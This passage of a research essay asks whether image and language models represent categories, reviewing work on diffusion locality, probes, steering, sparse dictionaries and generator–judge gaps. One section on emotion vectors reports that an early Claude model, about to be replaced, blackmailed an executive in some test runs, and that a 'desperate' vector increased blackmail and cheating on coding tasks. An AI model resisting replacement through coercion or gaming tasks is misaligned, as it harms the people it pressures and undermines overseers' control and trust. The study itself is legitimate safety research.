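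These are very good predictions of individual pictures, most of which the networks had never seen. The results for CIFAR10 and faces are the most impressive, because pictures of clothing are so alike that even a copy of the wrong shirt matches fairly well. But the early stages are local only in a loose sense. The pictures of faces are only 32 pixels wide, so a patch 17 pixels wide can cover a good part of the face.

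Convolutional networks usually surround a picture with a border of zeros, which also gives them information about where nearby pixels are. When Kamb and Ganguli instead joined opposite edges of the picture, a network trained on digits produced something more like a texture. So the network's apparent knowledge that a digit is a single shape in the middle came partly from the border.

### Trousers with three legs

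The clothing networks sometimes produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. Given the same noise, the formula produced the same faults, and it also shows why they occur. In roughly the last third of generation, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so whether a leg develops on the left can't depend on how many legs are developing elsewhere, and nothing in the calculation counts them. The faults occurred even though the networks and the formula had both received a class label, such as "trousers", for each picture.

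The ordinary trousers matter more to the question about categories, because the same process produces them. If a formula that never takes account of the whole garment also predicts the trousers with two legs, they are not evidence that the network represents trousers. Anyone who saw only the successes would probably overestimate what the network represents.

The process may still contain information about categories. The digit networks had no labels, but someone could probably use the training patches with the largest weights to predict which digit was forming. If so, the formula encodes the digit but doesn't represent it, because it uses each patch only to set the value of one pixel and never uses anything as a sign that the digit is, for example, a seven.

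### What attention adds

Most modern image generators have attention layers, which break the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli compared their unmodified formula with a publicly available UNet with attention, trained on CIFAR10, using the patch sizes they had chosen for the ResNet. The median match was 0.77, down from 0.90 for the UNet without attention, compared with 0.48 for copying.

Some of the network's pictures were meaningless jumbles that closely matched the formula's. Others showed a recognisable object and looked little like the formula's output. In the largest group, the network's picture resembled the formula's but was more coherent, as if the network had cut an object out of the mosaic and smoothed the background behind it. The local theory doesn't predict these objects, and Kamb and Ganguli leave the role of attention to future work.

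A match of 0.77 may also make the theory look more complete than it is. The measure compares pixels, so two pictures with similar colours and layout can match closely even if only one contains a recognisable frog.

The merged dogs that Zhang and colleagues got from DiT-XL, a much larger network, suggest that the theory partly applies there too. They restricted attention to nearby patches, but information could still travel further through successive layers, so a strictly local version might have done even worse. When they added only a little noise to a clean picture, however, the restricted network usually restored the right class, and with wider patches it could do so from noisier pictures. Local patterns may therefore be enough in large models too, once speciation is over and the picture only needs finishing.

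### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the design of convolutional networks. But transformers also produce new pictures, with no built-in preference for nearby pixels, and a UNet could use the whole picture if training favoured it. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that networks learn to rely on nearby pixels because of the pictures they train on.

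Their argument uses the Wiener filter, which is the best denoiser that only multiplies pixel values by fixed numbers and adds them up. The filter breaks a noisy picture into the patterns along which the training pictures vary. If a pattern has variance $\lambda^2$ across the training pictures and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the filter keeps a fraction $\lambda^2/(\lambda^2+\sigma^2)$ of that pattern. With noise of variance 1, it keeps 90 per cent of a pattern with variance 9 but only 9 per cent of one with variance 0.1. In varied photographs, nearby pixels usually have similar values, so the filter estimates each pixel mainly from its neighbours. Lukoianov and colleagues found that trained networks of different designs relied on much the same pixels as the filter.

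On a collection of centred faces, the networks were not local, since pixels in one eye depended on pixels in the other. In a more direct test, Lukoianov and colleagues imperceptibly edited the training pictures so that chosen distant pixels varied together. The trained network then relied on those pixels. They also put patch shapes calculated from the data into Kamb and Ganguli's formula, which then matched trained networks better and no longer required fitting the patch size to a network.

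The editing experiment is strong evidence that the data determine which pixels a network relies on, but the network's design may also matter. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) describes slightly different UNets trained on the same 1,000 faces and started from the same noise. Only some of them reproduced training pictures, a difference the data alone can't explain.

On the other hand, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, cite findings that networks of different designs often turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures, even when trained on separate parts of a collection. The size of the training set may account for the difference, since a network can memorise 1,000 faces more easily than a large collection. Niedoba and colleagues also show that the rival formulas belong to one family and differ mainly in how they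 choose the patches. All the formulas they tested matched a trained network better when pixels in a patch could count partially, rather than only fully or not at all.

If the data determine how local a network is, the local-patterns view can't be true of every category. A network that learns from centred faces will use whatever distant pixels help. But a network can use distant pixels without representing a category. The Wiener filter connects one eye with the other, but it applies the same fixed numbers to every picture, so it couldn't connect distant stripes only when the animal is a zebra. That would require its calculation to change with the kind of animal. The earlier results on speciation are therefore harder to explain with a simple filter than the results on faces are.

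### New combinations from local rules

Locality causes errors such as three-legged trousers, but it can also help a model produce things it has never seen. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained models on computer-drawn scenes of one to three objects, then had them generate scenes with more than three. Each model received the positions where objects should appear.

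One model received a grid marking the position of every object, and it handled scenes with up to seven objects. Another received the same positions as a list and handled no more than three. A third received a grid marking only one object, chosen at random, and handled two. In the first model, each part of the picture depended mainly on nearby pixels and position markers, while in the other two it also depended on distant markers.

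To test whether this was the cause, Bradley rebuilt the unsuccessful models so that each part of the picture could use only nearby pixels and markers. Both models could then draw nine objects. This is good evidence that a local rule, something like "if there is a marker here, draw an object here", was responsible. The rule works for nine objects as well as for three because it doesn't depend on how many there are.

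Local rules are most likely to be enough for categories whose parts don't constrain one another. A scene can have three objects or nine, so a model can generate one without keeping count. Local rules are less likely to be enough for trousers, which need the right number of legs, or for a condolence letter, whose opening and closing have to be about the same death.

Many requests also can't work through local markers. In a request for a watercolour of a cat eating sushi, the word "watercolour" affects every pixel. Bradley extends the theory to such cases by supposing that the rules apply to learned features instead of pixels, so that features for style depend on the words about style and features for content depend on the words about content. In SDXL, a large text-to-image model released in 2023, Bradley found that pixels depended mostly on nearby pixels, but that different pixels did not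 depend on separate parts of the prompt. Bradley did find evidence of this separation among the network's learned features.

If large models work like this, the local-patterns view conflicts less with the view that models encode categories, because a rule connecting the word "watercolour" with a set of style features needs something inside the network that carries information about style. The case against internal categories is strongest for small convolutional networks, where Kamb and Ganguli can predict the finished picture without any such features.

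### Narrow rules in text and action sequences

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the patch theory to pictures made of discrete tokens, where the distance between two patches is the number of tokens that differ. Locality greatly reduces what such a model has to learn. With two possible tokens, there are $2^{1024}$ different 32-by-32 pictures but only 512 3-by-3 patches.

Modern language models can draw on thousands of earlier words, not just a fixed patch of nearby ones. The corresponding claim about them is therefore that they rely on many narrow rules, each of which works in a limited range of situations, rather than on one coherent model of what the text is about.

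For example, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of several language models that do simple sums. They found a collection of neurons that each follow a simple rule, such as becoming active when the answer falls within a certain range, rather than a general procedure like the one children learn. Each rule only narrows down the answer, but together the rules usually pick out the right one.

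Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on the turns that taxis make through Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets. The models also failed much more often when forced to take detours. A model trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better than those trained on sensible routes, perhaps because its training data included more of the odd situations that detours lead to.

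In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to fit its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program's formulas made no physical sense, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

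The researchers conclude that the model had learned rules suited to its original task instead of Newtonian mechanics. That seems right, but the task didn't require Newtonian mechanics. Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit decades before Newton explained the orbit by a force. The experiment therefore refutes the idea that a model that predicts something well must have found the explanation people would give, but not the weaker claim that accurate prediction forces a model to encode whatever the predictions depend on.

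Other small transformers do seem to have coherent internal models. The one that Shai and colleagues trained kept track of five hidden processes that its training data didn't label. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves. They could read the state of the board from its internal activity, and changing that activity changed the moves it predicted.

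Vafa, Chang and colleagues also tested models trained on Othello. They found that after some further training to report the board, a model sometimes got discs wrong but reported a board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because a model can contain information about the whole board even if the part that affects the next move carries over most readily to a new task.

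A model that uses narrow rules may still represent categories. For example, a neuron that activates when the answer to a sum lies between 150 and 180, and makes such answers more likely, arguably represents the small category of answers in that range. But a collection of these rules may lack a single state that represents the larger category and affects everything that depends on that category.

The experiments on orbits and taxi routes used transformers trained on a single kind of data, so they provide little evidence about large language models, which have also been trained on physics textbooks and descriptions of Manhattan. But a language model can also be tested with the equivalent of a detour, such as a request for a condolence letter to a widow who is relieved that her husband has died. A model that relied on narrow rules about wording would probably still offer its deepest sympathy,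 whereas one that represented the purpose of the letter would have a basis for writing something else. A suitable letter would be weaker evidence for such a representation than a bad letter would be against it, because the training data may include letters that people have written to relieved widows.

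## What has been found inside trained models

Even a good letter to the relieved widow wouldn't show whether an internal state representing its purpose had shaped it. Researchers can look for such a state directly. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. Nobody can tell from the raw numbers whether they belong to a condolence letter or an invoice, so researchers use probes, interventions and sparse dictionaries to study them.

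### Reading and changing a model's activity

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write pairs of new sentences with the same structure. Only one sentence in each pair involved the concept. In one pair for ambition, Jake aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah needs her followers to see something. The researchers ran thousands of these sentences through open language models and trained each probe to separate the two groups using the activity of a single layer. In Llama-3-8B, the probes did far better than chance at every layer after the initial encoding of the words.

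A probe can also succeed by learning the concept from its training sentences instead of finding it in the model. Researchers can guard against this by scrambling the labels or the model's activity and checking that accuracy collapses, or by using a smaller probe. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that probes with fewer than 80 adjustable numbers still worked well, which suggests that the probes were mostly detecting what the models had already learned.

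Another problem is that the activity may contain little more than the words of the text. A probe could identify condolence letters because the activity preserves the word "condolences". *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures what a model's activity adds to a baseline, such as the identity of each word. With this baseline, information about parts of speech was accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

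Probes only show what someone could read from the activity. To find out whether the activity matters, researchers intervene on it, often by adding a direction $v$ to the activity $h$ with some strength $\beta$:

$$h'=h+\beta v$$

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting one, to change its output. If $v$ is the direction that distinguishes sad stories from others, adding it should make the model's writing sadder, and subtracting it should make the writing less sad.

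Both methods require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse dictionary doesn't. It relies on the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has numbers in each list, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few of them at a time. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns the directions. In a common version it computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b))),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b$$

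Here $x$ is the original activity and $z$ is a much longer list of numbers. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each position in $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction. People interpret a feature by looking at the texts or image patches that activate it most strongly.

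### Testing for representation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* explains how to test the three conditions for representation: information, use and misrepresentation. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the model's activity meets the information condition, because that success guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information between the activity and the property being probed.

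To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers remove it, leave everything else alone and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Removing the information about whether the subject is singular should make the model give each verb about 50 per cent. If it switched to "was" instead, its output might be worse, but that wouldn't be evidence that it had been using the information about number.

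The test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake by the model. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that an internal state marks "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can change that state until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word.

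Both tests are difficult because they must change the information about one property without disturbing the rest, and the same numbers carry information about many properties. An attempt to remove information about number might also scramble information about sentence structure, and the experimenter would then attribute the effect to the wrong property. Harding suggests also training probes for the other properties and checking that their readings hardly change. No experiment can check every property, so the evidence is a matter of degree. Harding also treats the three conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

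Yetman rejects the misrepresentation condition and argues that tying representation to one task makes claims about representation less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* also finds the condition redundant for its purposes. But the condition is useful for categories because mistakes can show which of two overlapping categories a state represents. For example, the email to the football coach would distinguish a state that represents condolence letters from one that represents sympathetic phrases, since only the first would be wrong about the email.

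### Objects and layout in pictures

The early evidence from image models concerned the arrangement of a scene. In 2023, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg trained probes that could predict, from Stable Diffusion's internal activity, how far away each part of a scene was and which part was the main object. Changing that activity changed the picture, which is evidence that the model uses the information it encodes. But depth and foreground are features of nearly every picture rather than categories that pictures fall under.

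Other researchers around that time turned image generators into classifiers. They added noise to a photograph, had the model remove it using each of several candidate captions, and chose the caption that gave the most accurate result. This shows that the model's output depends on the category in the right way. But the captions supply the categories, and the method compares outputs without identifying any internal state, so it doesn't show that the model represents those categories.

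Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, applied sparse dictionaries to an early version of Stable Diffusion. They named each feature after the objects that appeared where it was active. For the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background", the features showed roughly where the men and the trees would be before the first of 50 steps was complete, when the model's estimate of the finished picture still showed nothing recognisable. The prompt supplied the categories but not the positions, so the network must have worked out the layout from the noise.

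Tinaz and colleagues then tested whether the model used these features. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", they strengthened the apple feature in the bottom right and removed it elsewhere, and the apples appeared in the bottom right. Such changes worked early in generation but not later, once the composition had settled. These features therefore meet the first two conditions for representing a picture's subject. To test for misrepresentation, researchers would have to start with a picture the model got wrong and check whether correcting a feature fixed the picture.

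Many newer image generators are diffusion transformers, and single features can control quite specific attributes in them too. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to change part of a picture, for instance by making a dress red. They used a separate model that matches pictures with text to find a feature whose image patches fitted the difference between "red dress" and "dress". They then added that feature's direction to the network's activity wherever the dress was, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. Their 1,000 cases covered 100 colours, materials, textures and similar attributes.

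For comparison, they calculated a direction from the difference between the original generation and one whose prompt already described the change. With the best dictionaries, a single feature produced up to 86 per cent of the improvement this direction gave. This figure may be too high, because the researchers used the same model to choose the features and score the results, and picked the best strength for each case. The changes also spread beyond the chosen region. Still, this is good evidence that networks use features for redness or wood, although a picture can be entirely red without belonging to any particular category. Xu and colleagues also found that a single feature could help identify generated pictures containing nudity, which is closer to a category of picture but still concerns what the picture shows.

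In some experiments, the category may be represented in the text encoder, the part of the system that reads the prompt. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on Stable Diffusion's text encoder and amplified its features to steer the images. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) edited the encoded prompts of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to give characters blond hair and blue eyes while keeping the rest of the scene. These results show that the image network responds to categories in the encoded prompt, but they don't show that it has its own internal state for them.

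The earlier zebra example required a network's calculation to change with the kind of animal. Kang, Chen and Cheng provide some relevant evidence in *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026). They ranked the patches of a picture by how much attention a transformer gave them, then let a transformer use only the highest-ranked ones. With little noise, patches chosen for the particular picture helped more than patches chosen by any fixed rule. With a lot of noise, the nearest patches often worked as well or better.

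So the calculation adapts to the picture, but the test did not clearly show this at the stage when the animal is still undecided. It may have missed an effect there because it measured average error, which also failed to show the change of class in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

### Styles and the habits of painters

Researchers have looked for a separation between style and subject inside image models. In *The Cow of Rembrandt*, Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025) gave SDXL 16,000 prompts that combined 80 subjects with 50 artists and art movements. They recorded how strongly each part of the picture drew on each word of the prompt. On average, the regions that drew on the subject and style words overlapped less than the regions for other pairs of words. In a painting of a giraffe in the style of Analytical Cubism, for example, "giraffe" mostly affected the animal and the style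 words affected the rest.

Rembrandt was the only artist for whom the overlap was greater than usual. Asked for a cow in his style, SDXL dressed it in clothes, and the region for "Rembrandt" covered part of them. Asked for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mainly painted women, it added a woman. SDXL seems to have learned a painter's usual subjects as part of the painter's style. A person who knew what a style was would probably paint the cow without clothes, though they might well include them as a joke or parody.

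These maps are weak evidence of representation, because Ferrara and colleagues didn't intervene on the model. They also seem to conflict with Bradley's finding that different pixels in SDXL did not depend on separate parts of the prompt. One explanation is that the maps show where the network uses a word directly, but a word can also affect other pixels indirectly.

Interventions give better evidence. Tinaz and colleagues added the direction of a style feature across a whole picture. Doing this in the middle of generation changed the style but kept the composition, while doing it near the end changed only small details of texture. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) suppressed painters' styles in FLUX, a more recent generator, removing patterns such as swirling brushstrokes and highly saturated colours while preserving the main layout and objects. These models use internal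 states that affect style more than subject. But a swirling brushstroke can occur in a painting, an advertisement or a phone wallpaper, so a state for swirling brushstrokes isn't a state for paintings.

### Learning a style without the category of art

If a model needed the category of art to produce pictures in a painter's style, a model that had seen almost no art should struggle to do so. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on about 9 million photographs after removing pictures containing paintings, drawings and other art. They used a text encoder trained only on text, because the usual kind also learns from pictures. They then trained a small add-on for each of 17 artists on 9 to 50 paintings.

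The adapted model could apply the new styles to scenes the paintings didn't show. In a study with human judges, 76.2 per cent preferred its imitation of a style to that of Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name, although roughly a third of the pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set contained artwork. The comparison somewhat favoured the adapted model, because its add-on had trained directly on the artist's paintings. Ren and colleagues also compared it with a stronger method, which uses Stable Diffusion to copy a style from reference pictures, and judges chose the adapted model only 31.5 per cent of the time. That method worked much worse on the model trained on photographs, which suggests that training on art does help.

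Some art also remained in the training data. In a sample of 10,000 pictures that had passed the filter, the researchers found no paintings but about 70 pictures that contained other art, mostly sculptures, installations and logos. The text encoder may have learned facts about art from its training text, and the prompts for the new styles included the word "art". Ren and colleagues acknowledge that photographers' choices about composition and light may also have influenced the model.

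Even so, the experiment makes it unlikely that a model needs broad visual experience of art to reproduce a particular style. Ren and colleagues also estimated which training pictures had contributed most to each generated picture. For one in the style of Picasso, the top five were all paintings, but for those in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top ones were photographs. The model could apparently use what it had learned about ordinary scenes to fill in most of a picture.

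Work by Kang and colleagues suggests that a network can keep much of what it has learned about which parts of a face depend on one another while changing how it renders them. They adapted models of ordinary faces to related collections, then moved some of the changed parts back into the original models. Moving the parts that control which information attention selects left the faces closer to the originals. Moving the parts that process the selected information gave the faces more of the new appearance, including changes in face shape and stylisation. When they adapted models to faces from museum artworks, changing only the parts that control selection worked less well.

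The adapted model in *Opt-In Art* is like someone who has taken thousands of photographs and then copies a neighbour's watercolours without having heard of art. Xhignesse would count that person as a maker of art if the watercolours are art, because they intend to make pictures of that kind. The model's success doesn't show that it has a comparable intention. It also doesn't show that the model works without any category, since the add-on may encode the difference between the painter's pictures and photographs. The experiment separates a style from the broader category it belongs to, and doesn't address what paintings are for.

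### Emotion concepts in a language model

Comforting someone depends on how that person feels, so a letter's purpose is more closely connected with emotion than a picture's style is. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt it. The researchers averaged the model's activity over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed directions that also varied in emotionally neutral text. They called the resulting directions emotion vectors.

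The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers, although only one digit had changed and the user was just as cheerful. This is strong evidence that the vector carried information about the danger, beyond the wording itself. Such information is expected under the accuracy argument, since people's feelings affect what they say next.

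Steering showed that the vectors also affect behaviour. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it prefer that activity more, and adding the "hostile" vector had the opposite effect. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the vector's activity had predicted the model's preferences. In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common.

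Adding the "desperate" vector also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks, even when nothing it wrote sounded desperate. If the vector only tracked the tone of the writing, adding it would have changed the tone. This is good evidence for Harding's use condition, though adding a vector is a looser test than removing one kind of information and checking that the rest is intact. Sofroniew and colleagues don't take these results to show that the model feels emotions.

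For condolence letters, the most relevant vector is "loving". The researchers compared the model's activity at the end of a user's message with its activity just before the reply, using eight prompts where the reply should differ in emotion from the message. The "loving" vector was more active just before the reply for all eight prompts. In general, the emotion vectors just before the reply predicted its emotional content better than those at the end of the message did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.59. The model seems to prepare the tone of a reply before writing its first word.

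One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory as explanations. Adding the "loving" vector made it praise the user's extraordinary intuition and suggest painting scenes of healing, while subtracting the vector made it reject the belief more bluntly. Something in the model therefore controls how much its replies reassure people, and condolence letters are partly meant to reassure.

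This still doesn't represent a condolence letter's purpose. One of the eight prompts was about edible honey from an Egyptian tomb, so the "loving" vector applies to many warm replies that don't comfort anyone. A warm tone can also fail to comfort the relieved widow, who might prefer a short note that doesn't assume she is heartbroken. A state that represented the purpose would have to connect the tone with what the particular reader needs.

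The evidence about misrepresentation is less clear. The "loving" vector is especially active when the model agrees too readily with a user's mistaken beliefs. Subtracting it makes the model less agreeable but also harsher, so the change doesn't simply correct an error. The vector may be accurate in these cases, since Sofroniew and colleagues find that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the upcoming text, and an overly supportive reply is warm. A better test would use a message that the model misread as sad, and check whether correcting the "sad" vector also corrected the reply.

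The researchers didn't find a lasting state for how a character feels. When a text says that one friend is calm and another is angry, the vector for each friend's emotion becomes active again when the text later mentions that friend. This fits the earlier point that a transformer can reread its input instead of keeping a summary. A model writing to Margaret may therefore represent her grief only when it is relevant, rather than continuously.

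They also trained a probe to detect emotions that a character felt but might not show. It chose among 15 emotions, and its accuracy ranged from 39 to 83 per cent across different kinds of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues, even though they had tested it on dialogues it hadn't seen. Success on new examples from the same collection can therefore be misleading.

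### Planning a rhyme

Poems provide a clearer test of form. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, features were active for words that would rhyme with the first line and suit its meaning. The model ended the line with another rhyme when the researchers suppressed the feature for the planned word, and when they inserted the feature for a different word, it often wrote a sensible line ending in that word.

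These features meet the conditions for information and use, and they influence a whole line before the rhyming word appears. But each represents a possible last word, not the category of couplets. The model could produce a couplet without representing that category, by choosing a suitable ending and writing towards it. The experiment counts against the idea that text models choose each word based only on nearby words, but it doesn't show that they represent the kind of poem they are writing. It also doesn't show that they represent the poem's purpose, since a couplet can be a joke, an advertisement or an epitaph.

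The same methods could test more directly whether a model represents condolence letters as a category. Researchers could collect pairs of letters about the same death, one comforting the widow and the other from an insurer, so that a probe could not rely on the subject to tell them apart. They would also need comforting letters without stock phrases and insurers' letters that open with "We are sorry for your loss". If a probe still separated the two groups, the researchers could remove the information it used while the model wrote a new letter. The letter should then stay on the same subject but become less considerate, perhaps by mentioning the husband's debts. If it only lost its greeting or became ungrammatical, the intervention would have affected something else.

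### Whether the features are really there

A sparse dictionary can be accurate overall and still miss most categories. Xu and colleagues trained 150 dictionaries on image generators. One reconstructed its generator's activity almost perfectly but used only 1.5 per cent of the dictionary's features, and even fewer had enough example pictures for anyone to interpret them. Failing to find a feature for condolence letters would therefore be weak evidence that a model had no state for them.

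Researchers may also find concepts that a model does not really encode. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) cites large comparisons in which only a fraction of dictionary features reappeared when researchers repeated the training from a different random start. Those that did tended to belong to a small set that mattered to how the model worked. Shani argues that we still need criteria to distinguish a concept that a model really encodes from a feature that merely correlates with the tool used to find it.

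The instability may come from the dictionary rather than the model, because two dictionaries can divide the same activity differently. One might have a single feature for condolence letters while another has separate features for deaths, sympathy and formal correspondence, and both could reconstruct the activity equally well. A feature for condolence letters in one dictionary therefore can't show that the model itself treats them as a single category.

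Interventions only partly solve this problem, because a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use it. Steering with a feature for condolence letters might produce a convincing letter just by making many sympathetic words more likely. The evidence would be stronger if the same feature reappeared in independently trained dictionaries and removing it affected letters the model was already writing. The emotion vectors don't depend on unstable dictionaries, since Sofroniew and colleagues calculated them from averages over labelled stories. But the researchers chose the labels, and so chose which categories to look for. The method can show that a model distinguishes sadness from fear, but not that the model would divide emotions as the labels do.

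## Whether models recognise and explain what they can produce

Researchers can also leave a model's internal activity alone and test whether it can recognise and explain the kinds of thing it produces.

### Why making and judging should go together

If a model uses a single representation of haiku both to write and to recognise them, a mistake in that representation should affect both tasks. A person who thinks haiku have lines of five, eight and five syllables will write them that way and will also accept other people's poems with the same fault. A model that writes correct haiku but accepts faulty ones is probably not using the same representation for both tasks.

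There is also a mathematical reason to expect a good generator to be a good judge. A text model can be used as a classifier through Bayes' rule, as researchers have done with image generators. If a letter is 50 times as probable after a request for a condolence letter as after an equally common request for an insurer's letter, the probability that it is a condolence letter is 50/51, or 98 per cent. But someone outside the model has to do this calculation. A user who asks "Is this a condolence letter?" gets a reply that is probable under the model, which need not agree with the calculation. A model can therefore fail a test of recognition even if its probabilities separate the two kinds of letter very well.

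*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) calls a model consistent if it can generate exactly the responses it would accept as valid. Even in a consistent model, generating differs from validating because it also requires choosing among the valid responses. A model might accept two condolence letters equally readily but be a thousand times more likely to write one of them.

### The generative AI paradox

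In 2023, many people noticed that models could produce expert-looking work and then make elementary mistakes about it. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to generate without acquiring the understanding that people nearly always need first. Their hypothesis compares a model with a person who is equally good at generating:

$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t)\;\Rightarrow\;u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\epsilon$$

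Here $g$ and $u$ measure how well a person or model generates and understands in task $t$, and $\epsilon$ is a reasonably large gap. Under the hypothesis, a model understands less well than a person who generates equally well, but it may still be better at understanding than at generating.

"The Generative AI Paradox" tested understanding in two ways. In the first, a model chose the right answer from a list, in a task that it could also answer freely. In the second, it answered questions about something a model had generated. The text experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets covering dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension and common sense. Paid workers rated the free answers and also did the selection tasks themselves. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at generating answers but did worse at selecting them, and on 7 of them both models did. The workers also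 tended to prefer GPT-4's answers to human-written ones, often because GPT-4's were longer and more elegant.

GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on how plausible the wrong options were. In a task about summaries of news articles, it always chose the right summary when the others were off topic, but only 19 per cent of the time when the others were subtly wrong. People did about equally well with both. GPT-4 could evidently recognise what an article was about, but it had trouble checking the details. A similar test for condolence letters would need wrong options that are harder to rule out than invoices and recipes, and could include a letter that speaks appropriately of the dead man but also asks his widow for a loan.

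GPT-4 made mistakes in answering questions about its own writing that a human author would rarely make. It wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. West and colleagues found that people answered questions about the models' texts better than the models that had written them. They did not test how well people answer such questions about their own stories, but assumed that people could do so almost perfectly.

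The results for images are weaker evidence about whether the same representation is used to generate and to judge, because different systems did each. Midjourney generated the pictures, CLIP and OpenCLIP chose among them, and BLIP-2, BingChat and Bard answered questions about them. The comparison with people also relied on the assumption that an average person could not draw as well as Midjourney. That seems safe, but in absolute terms CLIP and OpenCLIP matched pictures to prompts more accurately than Midjourney followed prompts.

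Whether the two abilities vary together is better evidence about whether they share a single representation than the size of the gap between them. Across the 13 text datasets, selection and generation were more closely linked in people than in GPT-4. But 13 datasets are few, and the human answers came with the datasets, so the workers who did the selecting had not written them.

All these models are long superseded, and later work on language models has found differences in both directions between how well they produce answers and how well they evaluate them. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (2024) found that four models were worse at evaluating answers to trivia questions than at answering the questions, though they sometimes evaluated answers correctly in areas where they answered poorly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes models as better at verifying facts than at producing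 them. Verifying a fact usually means choosing between "true" and "false", whereas producing it means getting a whole series of tokens right. Similarly, people can recognise a name in a list when they can't recall it.

### Drawing and describing with one model

Some newer systems can both generate pictures and answer questions about them, so the same model can be tested as both maker and judge. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. For instance, the model might have to say who someone is in one version and produce an image of him in the other. In another kind of question, the model is shown three ducks and two birds and must swap the numbers.

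On questions about general knowledge, an open model called Bagel was right 88 per cent of the time in words and 59 per cent in pictures. It got both versions right 52 per cent of the time, which is about what we would expect if the two abilities were unrelated (0.88 × 0.59 ≈ 0.52). Bagel failed to answer in words about 11 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly with a picture, close to its overall failure rate in words of 12 per cent. The figures for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image also fit unrelated abilities. Emu3.5 is an exception. It was right 60 per cent of the time in words and 58 per cent in pictures, and it got both right 48 per cent of the time, compared with the 35 per cent expected if the abilities were unrelated.

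These figures don't show that Bagel lacks a shared representation of a landmark such as the Eiffel Tower. Many people can name the tower but can't draw it well. But a model that used the same knowledge to draw the tower and to name it should rarely draw it correctly and then fail to name it.

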